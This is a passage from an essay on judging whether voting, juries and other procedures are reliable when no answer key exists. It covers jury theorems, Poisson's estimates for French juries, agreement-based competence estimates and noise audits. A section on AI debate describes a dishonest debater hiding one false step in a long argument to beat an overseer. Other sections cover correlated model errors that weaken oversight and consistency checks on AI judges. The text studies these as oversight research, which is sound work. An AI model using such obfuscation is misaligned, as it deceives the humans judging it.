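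| Voters | Competence 0.45 | Competence 0.49 | Competence 0.51 | Competence 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 16% | 42% | 58% | 84% |
| 1,001 | 0.1% | 26% | 74% | 99.9% |
| 10,001 | under 0.01% | 2% | 98% | over 99.99% |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin that is biased towards the truth. If the coin lands on the right answer 51% of the time, then in 10,001 tosses the share of right answers will almost certainly be close to 51%, and so above half. By the same reasoning, a coin that lands on the right answer 49% of the time will almost certainly give a share below half.

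The same theorem can therefore show that a large electorate is nearly always right or that it is nearly always wrong, depending on a difference of two percentage points in the voters' competence. The theorem does not determine what that competence is. Even with an answer key, an examiner would have to mark about 9,600 of a voter's answers to estimate that voter's competence to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Without an answer key, statisticians can sometimes estimate competence from how often voters agree with one another, but they need further assumptions.

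### Knowing that voters are above the threshold

In *Making truth safe for democracy*, Estlund's argument against rule by experts leads to his remark about independent access to the truth. The redundancy objection applies to experts too, if the only way to confirm their answers is to work them out independently. A car owner can recognise a good mechanic because everyone agrees that a car should run smoothly. In politics, people disagree about goals as well as means, so success is much harder to identify.

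Estlund thinks the jury theorem faces the same problem. Voters' average competence may well be above one half, but a reasonable citizen could doubt it, and we would have no list of correct answers to persuade her with.

He adds that anyone who could establish the voters' average competence would probably also know something about which voters were more competent. That information could justify taking the vote away from the less competent. Suppose three voters have competences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. Their majority is right 79% of the time, so they would do better to let the first voter decide alone. Estlund concludes that we don't know enough to apply the jury theorem unless we also know enough to justify rule by an elite.

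This last step does not seem to follow. Suppose a town votes by secret ballot on a hundred factual questions and later learns the answers. The totals would show what share of the votes was correct but not who cast the correct ones, so the town could know that its voters are competent on average without knowing whom to exclude. This does not help with questions of justice, because we do not later learn the answers in the same way.

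Estlund later gave two reasons to think the competence assumption is less modest than it looks. The first is that people who think systematically can also make systematic mistakes. If Democrats and Republicans in Congress always vote against each other on some class of issues, one party is right exactly when the other is wrong, so if one is right 60% of the time, the other is right only 40%. Someone guessing at random would do better than the second party, so we can't assume that thinking about a question makes someone better than chance.

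The second reason is what Estlund calls the disjunction problem. Random guessing is right 50% of the time with two options but about 33% with three, and the number of options often depends on the question's wording. Several blind men who each touch a different part of an elephant might be asked whether it is an elephant. "No" covers hippos, rhinos, horses and every other animal. Each man knows so little that "no" is the sensible answer, and all of them may give it. So we can't expect people to be right at least half the time just because a question has two possible answers.

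Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, reply that this matters only when one option is much more specific than the other. If the choice is between one exact design for a bridge and every other possible bridge, voters will probably fail to recognise the exact design even when it is the best. Most choices are less lopsided. They also argue that systematic incompetence is unstable, because a voter who notices that she is usually wrong can become usually right by reversing her judgements. They add that to accept the competence assumption, we need to know only that voters are more likely to be right than wrong, not the exact probability.

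The reply about reversing judgements works for a weather forecaster, who finds out every day whether she was right. A voter who is usually wrong about justice gets no such correction, and she would need to know some of the answers to notice her mistakes. Having to show only that voters are better than chance, and not by how much, is also of limited help, because that is the hard part to show and is what a sceptical citizen doubts.

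### Why the two premises do not fit together

Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, points out that one defence of the theorem's two premises relies on a different probability for each. The first premise is that each judge in a court is right more than half the time. The defence is that misleading evidence is rare, which concerns a case drawn at random from a large class. The second premise is that the judges' mistakes are independent. Here the defence is that if we hold fixed the evidence and discussion the judges share, and they vote in secret, nothing remains that could connect one judge's mistake with another's. This concerns one particular case.

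If an innocent defendant cries out "I am guilty" to protect the real murderer, the judges' votes may well be independent once we hold the outburst fixed. But each judge is very likely to convict, so each has low competence in this case, and adding more judges makes a wrong verdict more likely. An observer can see that the evidence points strongly towards guilt, and can infer that the judges' competence is either very high or very low. The observer can't tell which without knowing whether the defendant did it. Dietrich thinks that determining the judges' competence may be even harder than answering the original question.

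If we consider a case drawn at random instead, judges are plausibly right most of the time, but their errors are no longer independent. If we learn that 99 of 100 judges got a case wrong, the evidence was probably misleading, so the remaining judge probably got it wrong too. A secret ballot stops judges from copying one another's votes, but they still heard the same witnesses, and they may have had the same training or sat in the same overheated courtroom. So we can usually tell that the independence premise is false for a random case, and we cannot tell whether the competence premise is true for a fixed one.

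Even a little dependence between voters can remove the benefit of a large electorate. Suppose voters with a competence *p* of 0.51 sometimes copy an equally competent opinion leader and otherwise judge for themselves. Dietrich and Spiekermann report that a huge electorate stays nearly infallible only if each voter copies the leader with a probability below 1 − 1/(2*p*), which here is just under 2%. Above that level, the majority is wrong whenever the leader is, so even the majority of a million voters is right only 51% of the time.

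The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that theorems with the conclusion that large democracies are infallible might be arguments against their own premises, because nobody believes that conclusion.

### A theorem with weaker premises

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) tried to repair Condorcet's jury theorem. They assume that votes are independent once we fix the problem, including every cause the voters share. They then need a premise about competence that allows for misleading problems, because high average competence is not enough. Suppose half of all problems are easy and half are difficult, and each voter has a 99% chance of getting an easy problem right and a 49% chance of getting a difficult one right. A single voter is right 74% of the time. A majority of 1,001 voters gets nearly all the easy problems right but only 26% of the difficult ones, for a total of 63%. With 10,001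 voters, the total falls to 51%.

Their new premise rules this out by requiring that competence on a randomly chosen problem be above one half by any given amount at least as often as it is below one half by the same amount. For example, voters must face problems on which their competence is 0.7 at least as often as problems on which it is 0.3. Under this premise, larger groups do at least as well as smaller ones, but they do not approach infallibility. In the limit, a majority is right on every problem where competence is above one half, wrong on every problem where it is below one half, and right half the time where it equals one half.

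Suppose each voter has a 60% chance of being right on 80% of problems and a 40% chance on the rest. One voter is then right 56% of the time, the majority among three voters 59%, and the majority among 1,001 voters about 80%. Adding more voters brings no further improvement. To do better, the group would have to make difficult problems easier, and Dietrich and Spiekermann see a role for education and deliberation in doing so. In Condorcet's version, both seemed unnecessary because a large crowd was nearly infallible without them, and deliberation seemed harmful because it threatened independence.

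This theorem is far more believable, but we learn little from its limit about how reliable an actual electorate is. A problem counts as easy if each voter is more likely than not to get it right, and a very large electorate gets almost exactly the easy problems right. Anyone who could count the easy problems would therefore already know the electorate's reliability. The theorem is more useful for comparing large groups with small ones, which requires only that competence be a given distance above 50% at least as often as it is the same distance below. This is still hard to check. A high average isn't enough, since the voters who average 74% in the earlier example fail the requirement. An audit would have to record how the votes split on each question and compare every split with a correct answer.

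### Diversity and ability

The jury theorems leave out discussion. In 2004 the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem about group problem solving that became known by the slogan "diversity trumps ability". In their model, one member of the group starts from a possible solution and improves it until they get stuck. Another member then continues from there, and the group stops when nobody can improve the solution further.

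Suppose there are four solutions, A, B, C and D, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. Ann can get to D from A or C, but gets stuck at B. Ben can get to D from B, but gets stuck at A and C. If each starting point is equally likely, Ann averages 3.5 points and Ben averages 3, so Ann is the better problem solver. But ten copies of Ann still get stuck at B, while Ann and Ben together always reach D.

Hong and Page assumed that all solvers rank the solutions in the same way and never exchange a better one for a worse one. They also assumed that no solver always finds the best solution, that somebody in the pool can improve on any solution except the best, and that one solver is better on average than all the others. They then imagined drawing a very large number of solvers from the pool, with repetitions allowed. The top performers among them will all be copies of the best solver, so they get stuck at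 the same solutions. A large enough random group will contain every kind of solver, so it will not get stuck.

Hélène Landemore used this result to argue that the many can govern better than the few. She reasoned that a larger and more inclusive assembly will usually contain more ways of approaching a problem, and that this can matter more than how clever its members are. As with the theorems on voting, Williams doubts that we can easily tell whether an actual assembly meets this theorem's conditions.

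The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized the theorem itself in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She showed that it needs a further assumption, that no two solutions have the same value. Otherwise, solvers might keep moving the group back and forth between two equally good solutions, so that it never reached the best one. More importantly, she argued that the corrected theorem is trivial, because it compares copies of one solver, who is assumed to get stuck sometimes, with a group that is assumed never to get stuck. Hong and Page had also run simulations in which randomly chosen groups beat groups of the best individual performers, and Thompson attributed this to the benefits of randomness.

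Daniel Singer replied in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) that the variety of methods in the random groups does explain their success. In the same year, Patrick Grim and colleagues varied how random the values of neighbouring solutions were, and found that the advantage of diverse groups depended on it. When similar solutions had similar values, so that a method that worked in one place tended to work in another, groups of the best performers could outperform diverse ones.

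Singer's reply concerns the simulations and does not refute Thompson's main point about the theorem. The example of Ann and Ben still shows that a group of very able people with the same blind spot can do worse than a more varied group. But certifying an assembly requires knowing that its members' blind spots do not overlap, and that whenever one member finds an improvement, the others recognise it as one. Engineers trying to make a bridge lighter can recognise an improvement by comparing the designs' weights, but citizens who disagree about whether a tax is just rank the solutions differently, so the theorem does not apply to them.

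### Debate between AI systems

Some proofs about AI systems require much less of the people involved. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed that two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge who could not have found the answer alone. A board game illustrates why this might work. Finding out whether White can force a win from some position could require searching through an enormous number of possible games. But if one debater plays White and the other plays Black, the judge only has to check that the moves are legal and see who wins. If White can force a win, a debater who says so and plays perfectly will win the debate.

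Irving and his co-authors turned this into a theorem. They modelled the judge as a polynomial-time computer, meaning that the number of steps it can take grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If a single system presents an argument, the judge can settle questions in the class NP, whose answers are easy to check given the right evidence. If two perfect players debate, the judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, although nobody has proved it.

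The theorem assumes that the judge makes no mistake in the final check and that both debaters always find the best move. The second assumption is very strong, because the honest debater might need more computing power than anyone will ever have. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed debates in which the honest side needs only a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with far more computing power. The honest side must have a step-by-step method of reaching the answer, and the judge must be able to check each step.

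Many arguments do not come with such a method. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano called the resulting difficulty the problem of obfuscated arguments. Suppose a dishonest debater supports a false conclusion with an argument of 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false without being able to find the mistake. If she has to challenge one step and picks it at random, she has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the mistake.

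Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) offered a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover then picks a probability it considers too high or too low, and the two repeat the process on that claim until they reach a question the judge can answer. The estimator no longer has to find the mistake. It can give each of the 1,000 steps a probability of 99.9%, and if the steps are independent, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being sound. To win, the prover would have to show that particular estimates are too low, which is hard if it cannot tell where the mistake is either.

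With the same estimates, an honest prover whose 1,000 steps were all correct would also lose. The proof therefore guarantees success for true claims only if they have a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on very small changes in the probabilities. According to the paper, the method needs this condition to be useful but not to be safe. Where the condition fails, lying still does not benefit the prover, but some true claims will go unproved. The proof also assumes that the judge answers the small questions correctly and that training produces systems that play the game close to optimally.

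A proof that honesty is the best strategy does not show that a trained system will follow it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Marie Buhl and colleagues, 2025) says a developer would also have to establish that the system has become good at the debate game, that being good at it implies the system is mostly honest, that the system stays honest once people start using it, and that the setting tolerates some errors. Mathematics alone cannot establish any of these, and some require experiments.

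### Which premises are easier to check

All of these proofs replace the question of whether a procedure is reliable with the question of whether their premises are true, which helps only when the premises are easier to check than the procedure's answers. When an electorate chooses between two tax laws, finding out whether voters are better than chance at judging justice is no easier than finding out which law is just. The premise about the judge in an AI debate may be easier to check. Even if nobody can check the answer to the original question, researchers can test the judge on small questions whose answers they know and count the mistakes.

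Even so, testing the judge on a random sample of small questions could give a misleading result, because the debaters help choose which questions the judge will face. A judge who is right about 99% of small questions might still be wrong about the ones a dishonest debater steers the argument towards. Researchers would have to look for the judge's worst mistakes as well as measure the average error rate. They also need small questions that have agreed answers. Suppose a debate about assisted suicide comes down to whether relieving a patient's suffering matters more than protecting other patients from pressure. A judge can answer that question, but the researchers have no agreed answer to check the judge's against.

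## Evidence from agreement and consistency among judgements

Condorcet's jury theorem can be used to calculate how often a majority is right from how competent the voters are. Statisticians have also done the reverse, estimating voters' competence from records of their votes, without a list of correct answers. If this works, the first premise of the argument against certification is false, because we can learn how reliable a procedure is without comparing its answers with the correct ones.

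### Poisson and the French juries

The French mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson made an early attempt in 1837, in *Researches into the Probabilities of Judgements in Criminal and Civil Cases*. He objected to a formula of Pierre-Simon Laplace's that gave the probability of a wrong verdict based only on the number of votes on each side. According to the formula, a jury that convicts by seven votes to five is wrong about two times in seven, however well or badly its members understood the case. Laplace had also treated the accused as equally likely to be guilty or innocent before the trial, although the authorities had already found reason to detain them and send them to court.

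Poisson used French court records to estimate both the share of the accused who deserved conviction and the probability that a single juror was right. Until 1830 a French jury could convict by seven votes out of twelve, and juries convicted about 61% of the accused. In 1831 the law required eight votes, and the rate fell to about 54%. Poisson assumed that all jurors were equally accurate and that their errors were independent. Under these assumptions, the two unknowns determine how often at least seven jurors, or at least eight, will vote to convict. The two conviction rates therefore gave Poisson two equations, which he could solve for the two unknowns.

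According to *Jury Size and Jury Verdicts* (Solomon, 1983), Poisson estimated that 64% of the accused deserved conviction and that each juror was right with probability 0.75. A short calculation shows that these values fit. With such jurors, at least seven would vote to convict 94.6% of the accused who deserved it and 1.4% of those who did not. The overall conviction rate would be 0.64 × 0.946 + 0.36 × 0.014, or 61%. If at least eight votes were required, it would be 54%. Poisson also estimated that jurors were more accurate about crimes against property (0.78) than about crimes against persons (0.68).

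But the equations have another solution, in which 36% of the accused deserved conviction and each juror was right with probability 0.25. Courts that mostly tried innocent people before jurors who were usually wrong would have had exactly the same conviction rates. About 99% of convictions were correct under Poisson's preferred solution, while about 99% were mistaken under the other. Poisson knew this, and remarked that the high conviction rates of the French Revolution were no evidence that its courts had been fair. For ordinary times he assumed that most of the accused were guilty and that jurors were right more often than not, but he could not have learned either from the conviction rates.

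A year later another French mathematician, Jules Bienaymé, objected in *Probabilité des jugements et des témoignages* that such formulas gave a juror the same chance of error whether the accused deserved conviction or acquittal. A juror takes precautions before writing the "fatal yes" that he does not take before writing "no", so the two error rates should differ. Bienaymé thought that this and other complications left more unknowns than the published court statistics could supply equations for.

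In the 1970s Alan Gelfand and Herbert Solomon applied Poisson's model to American juries. Most of these had to be unanimous, so the final verdict did not show how individual jurors had judged the case. Gelfand and Solomon instead used 225 juries' first ballots, which Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel had collected for *The American Jury*. They estimated that 69% of the defendants were guilty and that each juror was right with probability 0.88. When they let this probability differ between guilty and innocent defendants, as Bienaymé had wanted, they got 0.86 for the guilty and 0.92 for the innocent. They too considered only solutions above one half, because they found it hard to believe that American jurors were usually wrong or that most defendants were innocent.

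### Three judges and no answer key

The same reasoning is easier to follow with three judges who answer a long list of yes-or-no questions. Suppose that each judge is as likely to be wrong when the correct answer is yes as when it is no, and that their errors are conditionally independent, meaning that one judge's mistake on a question makes another's no more likely. Call their competences *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃. Judges 1 and 2 agree when they are both right or both wrong, which happens with probability

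*p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂).

To simplify this, let *a* = 2*p* − 1 for each judge. This number is 1 for a judge who is always right, 0 for one who guesses, and −1 for one who is always wrong. Since *p* = (1 + *a*)/2, the probability of agreement is

[(1 + *a*₁)(1 + *a*₂) + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)]/4 = (1 + *a*₁*a*₂)/2.

If the two judges agree on 74% of the questions, then *a*₁*a*₂ = 0.48. Their competences might be 0.9 and 0.8, but one judge might also be always right and the other right 74% of the time. A third judge removes this uncertainty. Suppose judges 1 and 3 agree on 66% of the questions, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%. Then

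*a*₁*a*₂ = 0.48, *a*₁*a*₃ = 0.32 and *a*₂*a*₃ = 0.24.

So *a*₁² = 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64. If *a*₁ is 0.8, then *a*₂ is 0.6 and *a*₃ is 0.4, so the judges' competences are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. We worked this out without knowing the correct answer to any question.

However, *a*₁ could also be −0.8, in which case *a*₂ is −0.6, *a*₃ is −0.4, and the competences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. This is the mirror solution that Poisson noticed. More judges or more questions would not rule it out, because if we swap the correct and incorrect answers to every question, a judge who was right 90% of the time is now right 10% of the time, but the recorded answers stay the same.

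If one judge was usually wrong and the other two were usually right, we could still identify him, because he would agree with each of them less than half the time. But we cannot learn from agreement alone whether the whole panel is usually right or usually wrong. A few questions with known answers may be enough to settle that. If judge 1 gets three such questions right, that result is 729 times as likely with a competence of 0.9 as with a competence of 0.1. An audit like the one of the office with 10,000 claims needed 200 correct answers, so records of agreement can greatly reduce the number of known answers we need, provided that the questions they cover resemble the others.

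The method is much less useful for judges who are only slightly better than chance, because confirming that they are would take too many questions. Two judges with a competence of 0.52 agree on 50.08% of questions, and it would take about 1.5 million questions to distinguish that rate from 50% with 95% confidence.

### Medical tests and cultural knowledge

Doctors often have to evaluate a new test for a disease when no perfect test exists. They can't assume equal error rates in both directions, since a test may miss many sick people but rarely give a false alarm. Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (1980) that researchers can estimate these rates with just two imperfect tests if they give both to two populations in which the disease is not equally common. Each population provides three separate figures, because there are four possible combinations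 of results and their shares add up to 100%. The two populations therefore provide six figures, which matches the number of unknowns: the share of sick people in each population and two error rates for each test. The calculation requires that the tests' errors be conditionally independent and that each test have the same error rates in both populations.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, dealt with medical records in which a question could have more than two answers and observers could differ in the mistakes they made. In this kind of calculation, a statistician starts with a provisional answer to each question, such as the most common one, and estimates each observer's error rates as if those answers were correct. She then uses the error rates to revise the answers, giving more weight to observers who seem more accurate,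 and repeats the two steps until the figures stop changing. Machine-learning researchers use the same model to combine labels from several annotators. Starting from the most common answers usually leads to the solution in which most observers are right. This is often sensible, but the statistician has then ruled out the mirror solution, in which most observers are wrong, before looking for evidence.

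Anthropologists have a similar problem, because they don't know the correct answers to the questions they ask in an unfamiliar society. In *Culture as Consensus* (1986), A. Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder proposed cultural consensus theory. They assumed that an informant either knows the answer to a question or guesses. Someone who knows the answers to a share *a* of yes-or-no questions, and tosses a coin for the rest, is right with probability *a* + (1 − *a*)/2, or (1 + *a*)/2. Their measure of an informant's knowledge is therefore the same *a* as in the example with three judges. They tested the method on students' answers to a general knowledge test with known answers, and its estimates were close to the real scores. They also used it to study Guatemalan women's beliefs about illness. The women's answers fitted a single shared view of which diseases were contagious,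 but not of which were "hot" or "cold" in the traditional classification.

*Estimating Juror Accuracy, Juror Ability, and the Relationship Between Them* (2011) describes a comparable test in law, in which 1,318 adults eligible for jury service considered five short written cases. The study used a statistical model to infer the correct verdicts from their answers, and the inferred verdicts matched those that followed from the judge's instructions on the law. This is encouraging, but five cases are few, and many people could answer the questions in both this test and the one with students.

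In cultural consensus theory, the "correct" answer is whatever the society believes. If everyone in a village thinks that cold air causes a certain illness, an informant who says so is competent. That suits an anthropologist who wants to describe the village's beliefs, but not a doctor who wants to know the cause of the illness. Poisson made a similar distinction for juries. He said that his figures concerned whether the accused was "convictable", meaning that the case against him was strong enough to justify conviction, not whether he had committed the crime. When judges agree more often than chance would explain, something has led them to similar answers, but the agreement alone doesn't show that it was the truth.

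### Inferring competence from the size of a majority

Goodin and Estlund (2004) adapt this approach to elections in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*. They consider a large electorate whose members vote independently and are equally competent. If 60% of them vote for one option and 40% for the other, each voter had either a 60% or a 40% chance of being right. Poisson had drawn the same conclusion about very large juries. We still have to decide which figure to believe, but Goodin and Estlund think this is easier than deciding in the abstract whether voters are better than chance.

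They suggest that people who tend to trust their fellow citizens will find large majorities more persuasive than small ones. After a vote of 70% to 30%, such a person must conclude that voters were right either 70% or only 30% of the time, and may find the lower figure too low to believe. After a vote of 50.1% to 49.9%, either figure is easy to believe. The jury theorem by itself does not support this distinction. If voters are better than chance and the electorate is large enough, a majority of 51% is almost as certain to be right as one of 70%.

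But a large majority can also be a reason for suspicion. Goodin and Estlund imagine an electorate that is 90% white and 10% black, in which 90% of voters choose the same option on a racial issue. The voters may have divided by race. In 1964 about 98% of the US senators who voted supported the Gulf of Tonkin resolution, which authorised President Johnson to use force in Southeast Asia. Goodin and Estlund find it incredible that each senator had a 98% chance of being right about such a question, and just as incredible that each had a 2% chance. They conclude that the senators were relying on the same false account from Johnson rather than judging independently.

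This conclusion about the resolution seems right, but it depends on knowing something about politics. If 98% of a group said that Paris is the capital of France, a competence of 98% would be entirely believable. To interpret a majority, we therefore need some idea of how hard the question was and where people got their information. Williams includes Goodin and Estlund's proposal among the solutions he considers harder to defend than people usually think. The proposal can still help us notice a vote that neither high nor low competence would easily explain, but it can't show whether an ordinary majority of 60% was right.

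### When judges rely on the same source

A shared source can greatly increase agreement among judges. Suppose three judges use the same cue, such as a newspaper's opinion, which is right 60% of the time. Each judge follows the cue on 95% of questions and goes against it on the other 5%, independently of the other judges. Any two judges agree when both follow the cue or both go against it, so they agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of questions.

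A judge is right when she follows a correct cue or rejects a mistaken one, which happens with probability 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4, or 59%. The method for three judges gives *a*² = 0.81, so *a* = 0.9, and we would wrongly conclude that each judge is right 95% of the time, when 95% is how often she follows the cue. A majority vote is right only 59.9% of the time, whereas it would be right 99.3% of the time if the judges were independent with a competence of 0.95.

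Some failures of independence can be seen in the records, as in the American first ballots. If every juror had an independent 88% chance of being right, we would expect about 49 of the 225 juries to be unanimous and fewer than one (about 0.3) to split six to six. In Kalven and Zeisel's data, 69 were unanimous and 10 split evenly. This pattern would arise if some cases were easy for nearly all jurors and others were hard for nearly all of them. But in the newspaper example, the answers fit the assumption of independence perfectly, with the newspaper's opinion in place of the correct answer. Adding more judges who read the same newspaper would not reveal the mistake.

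AI developers face this problem when they ask several language models the same question and treat agreement as a sign that the answer is correct. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had three wrong options and the models chose among them at random, they would give the same one a third of the time. Models that shared a company or architecture tended to make similar mistakes, but the errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when they shared neither.

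*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, reports that as models have become more capable, their mistakes have become more similar. It also reports that a model acting as a judge tends to give higher scores to models that resemble it. So a second model's approval may be weaker evidence than it seems, especially if the developer chose that model for being among the most capable available.

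Both groups of researchers could measure shared errors because they used questions with known answers, so nobody can measure them in the same way on questions of justice. The results still give a reason to expect shared errors there. Many models learn from much of the same text, and a moral prejudice in that text could affect all of them.

### An estimate for American juries

In *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (2006; final version 2007), the statistician Bruce Spencer applied these ideas to real trials while allowing for shared error. He used data from 290 criminal trials in Los Angeles, Washington, the Bronx and Maricopa County, Arizona, in 2000 and 2001. The judge in each trial had told researchers how he or she would have decided the case without a jury.

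| | Jury acquitted | Jury convicted |
|---|---|---|
| Judge would have acquitted | 12.8% | 5.5% |
| Judge would have convicted | 17.6% | 64.1% |

Judge and jury agreed in about 77% of the trials, but they would have agreed in 62% even if their decisions had been unrelated, because both usually favoured conviction.

One agreement rate is not enough to estimate two separate competences, so Spencer first assumed that judges and juries were equally accurate and erred independently. Then *a*² = 2 × 0.769 − 1 = 0.538, which gives a competence of about 87%. The 80% agreement rate that Kalven and Zeisel found in more than 3,500 trials from the 1950s gives 89%.

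Without claiming that his assumptions were true, Spencer argued that 87% was probably too high if they were false. Judges have more legal experience than jurors and sometimes see more of the evidence, so they are probably at least as accurate on average. If they are right 10 percentage points more often than juries, the estimate for juries falls to 82%. A judge and jury also hear the same witnesses, and a convincing liar may mislead both. If this makes them agree 6.5 percentage points more often than they would with independent errors, the estimate is again 82%. Spencer could treat 87% as a ceiling without ruling out the mirror solution, on which juries are right only 13% of the time, because that figure is lower still.

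Spencer needed stronger assumptions to estimate the juries' accuracy and not just a ceiling on it. The judges and jurors had also rated the strength of the evidence, and he used these ratings in more elaborate statistical models. His two preferred models gave accuracy estimates of 83% and 85%. In one of them, the juries convicted 25% of the defendants who were not guilty and acquitted 14% of those who were guilty. About 10% of the people they convicted were not guilty, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. Another model, which Spencer rejected because it fitted the data less well, gave an estimate of only 1% for this share. He warned that the 290 trials were not a random sample, that false evidence could have affected both judge and jury, and that the estimates should be used only for planning further research.

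These results show that the rate of agreement is sometimes better evidence that a procedure falls short of a standard than that it meets one. If we required juries to be right 95% of the time, we would have good reason to think these juries fell short. We would have much less reason to be confident that they were right even 80% of the time, because we don't know how often judge and jury made the same mistake.

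### The least error that disagreement allows

We can get a limit of this kind without assuming that errors are independent. If we run a procedure twice on the same yes-or-no cases and the two runs disagree on 20% of them, their average error rate is at least 10%.

To prove this, suppose there are 100 cases. In each of the 20 cases where the answers differ, one run said yes and the other said no, so exactly one of them was wrong. That makes at least 20 wrong answers out of 200, or 10%. The runs may also have made the same mistake in some of the other 80 cases. In general, if *d* is the share of cases in which the runs differ and *b* is the share in which both are wrong, then

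average error rate = *d*/2 + *b*.

Without an answer key, we can observe *d*, the share of questions on which the two runs disagree, but not *b*, the share on which both are wrong. The average error rate is therefore at least *d*/2, but we can't tell from the two runs how much higher it is. In the newspaper example, the two judges differ on 9.5% of questions, so their average error rate must be at least 4.75%. It is actually 41%, because they are both wrong on another 36.25% of questions.

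The same reasoning applies to two different procedures. In Spencer's data, judge and jury disagreed in 23.1% of the trials, so their average error rate was at least 11.55%. If judges were at least as accurate as juries, then juries were right in at most about 88% of the trials. This limit is close to Spencer's ceiling of 87% but does not depend on his assumption about how judge and jury errors were related.

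Numerical judgements have a similar limit. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe a noise audit, in which an organisation asks several of its professionals to judge the same cases separately. They carried one out at an insurance company, where underwriters set premiums. The executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10% of the average of their two figures. The median difference was 55%, as between premiums of $9,500 and $16,700.

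If the right premium lies between those two figures, their errors add up to $7,200, and if it lies outside, they add up to more. The average error is therefore at least $3,600, whatever the right premium is. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein compare this to looking at a target from behind. We can see how widely the shots are scattered, but without seeing the bull's-eye we can't tell whether they are all off to one side. Similarly, if every underwriter charged the same premium and it was twice what it should be, we couldn't detect the error from the audit.

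These calculations assume that each case has a single correct answer. If a judge may reasonably sentence a burglar to either two or three years in prison, two judges who choose different sentences may both have decided correctly. It may still be unfair that the burglar's sentence depends on which judge was available, but that is a complaint about unequal treatment, which doesn't depend on there being one correct sentence.

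### Consistency checks on AI systems

Researchers can also look for inconsistency by changing a question in a way that should not affect the answer, or should affect it in a known direction. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr did this with AI systems whose answers are difficult to check. They found that a chess engine much stronger than any human player sometimes gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. An AI system that made bail decisions refused bail to one defendant but granted it after the researchers added a felony to his criminal record. We can recognize both failures without knowing who is winning the chess game or whether the defendant should get bail.

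The same kind of check works for predictions. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025), by Paleka and colleagues, gives the example of a system that predicts a 60% chance of victory for each of the two main parties in the same American presidential election. Someone who trusted these figures should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the Democrat wins, and 60 cents for the same kind of ticket on the Republican. The two tickets cost $1.20, but at most one will pay a dollar. The buyer loses at least 20 cents whoever wins, so we can tell before the election that the predictions are faulty.

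AI systems that judge other systems' answers have also done badly on such tests. In *Judging the Judges* (2025), Lin Shi and colleagues asked 15 language models to choose the better of two answers, then reversed the order and asked again. Some changed their choice, and the order mattered more when the answers were close in quality. If a judge's choice depends on the order in a fifth of the pairs, and one answer in each pair really is better, then at least a tenth of its choices across both orders are wrong. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Rajarshi Haldar and Julia Hockenmaier found that models often gave the same text different scores when they rated it again.

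A developer can respond by asking the judge several times, with the answers in both orders, and taking the most common choice. This will make the results more consistent, and often more accurate, but it will not correct a mistake that the judge makes nearly every time. A judge that favors long answers regardless of quality may choose the longer answer in every run.

A procedure can also easily be consistent without being reliable. A court that convicts everyone will give the same verdict each time it hears a case, and so will one that acquits everyone. Logical consistency across different questions is harder to achieve, but it still allows too many wrong answers. If ten yes-or-no questions about justice are logically independent, meaning that no combination of answers to some of them settles the answer to another, there are 1,024 consistent ways to answer them all. Only one of these is entirely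 correct, and someone could consistently defend the one that is wrong on every question.

People who know they will be judged on consistency may also find ways to become more consistent without becoming more accurate. Spencer warned against using the agreement rate between judges and juries to reward or punish anyone, because this could corrupt the rate as an indicator. Jurors could raise it by trying to guess what the judge thought.

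Consistency can be good evidence when we know that mistakes would probably have produced inconsistency. If a clerk adds up a long column of figures twice and gets the same total, the total is probably right, because a slip would be unlikely to produce the same wrong total both times. But if the clerk miscopied a figure before starting, both totals will be wrong in the same way, and the second calculation will not reveal the mistake. To judge how strong this evidence is, we therefore need to know which kinds of mistake the procedure tends to make.

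Paleka and colleagues found some evidence that AI forecasters that gave more consistent predictions also tended to have better Brier scores, a measure of accuracy based on the squared difference between each predicted probability and what happened. Consistency may therefore be a useful early sign of how well a forecaster will predict events that are still years away. But they could establish the correlation only with questions whose outcomes they had learned.

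## Evidence from the record on cases whose answers are known

The office could draw the 200 claims it audited at random from its 10,000, but people auditing a government have less choice of cases. Nearly everyone agrees that genocide is wrong and that a government should prevent famine if it can, but people disagree about which inheritance tax is just. We can learn about a government's tax decisions from its record on famine only if we have a reason to think that success on one goes with success on the other.

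### Estlund's list of disasters

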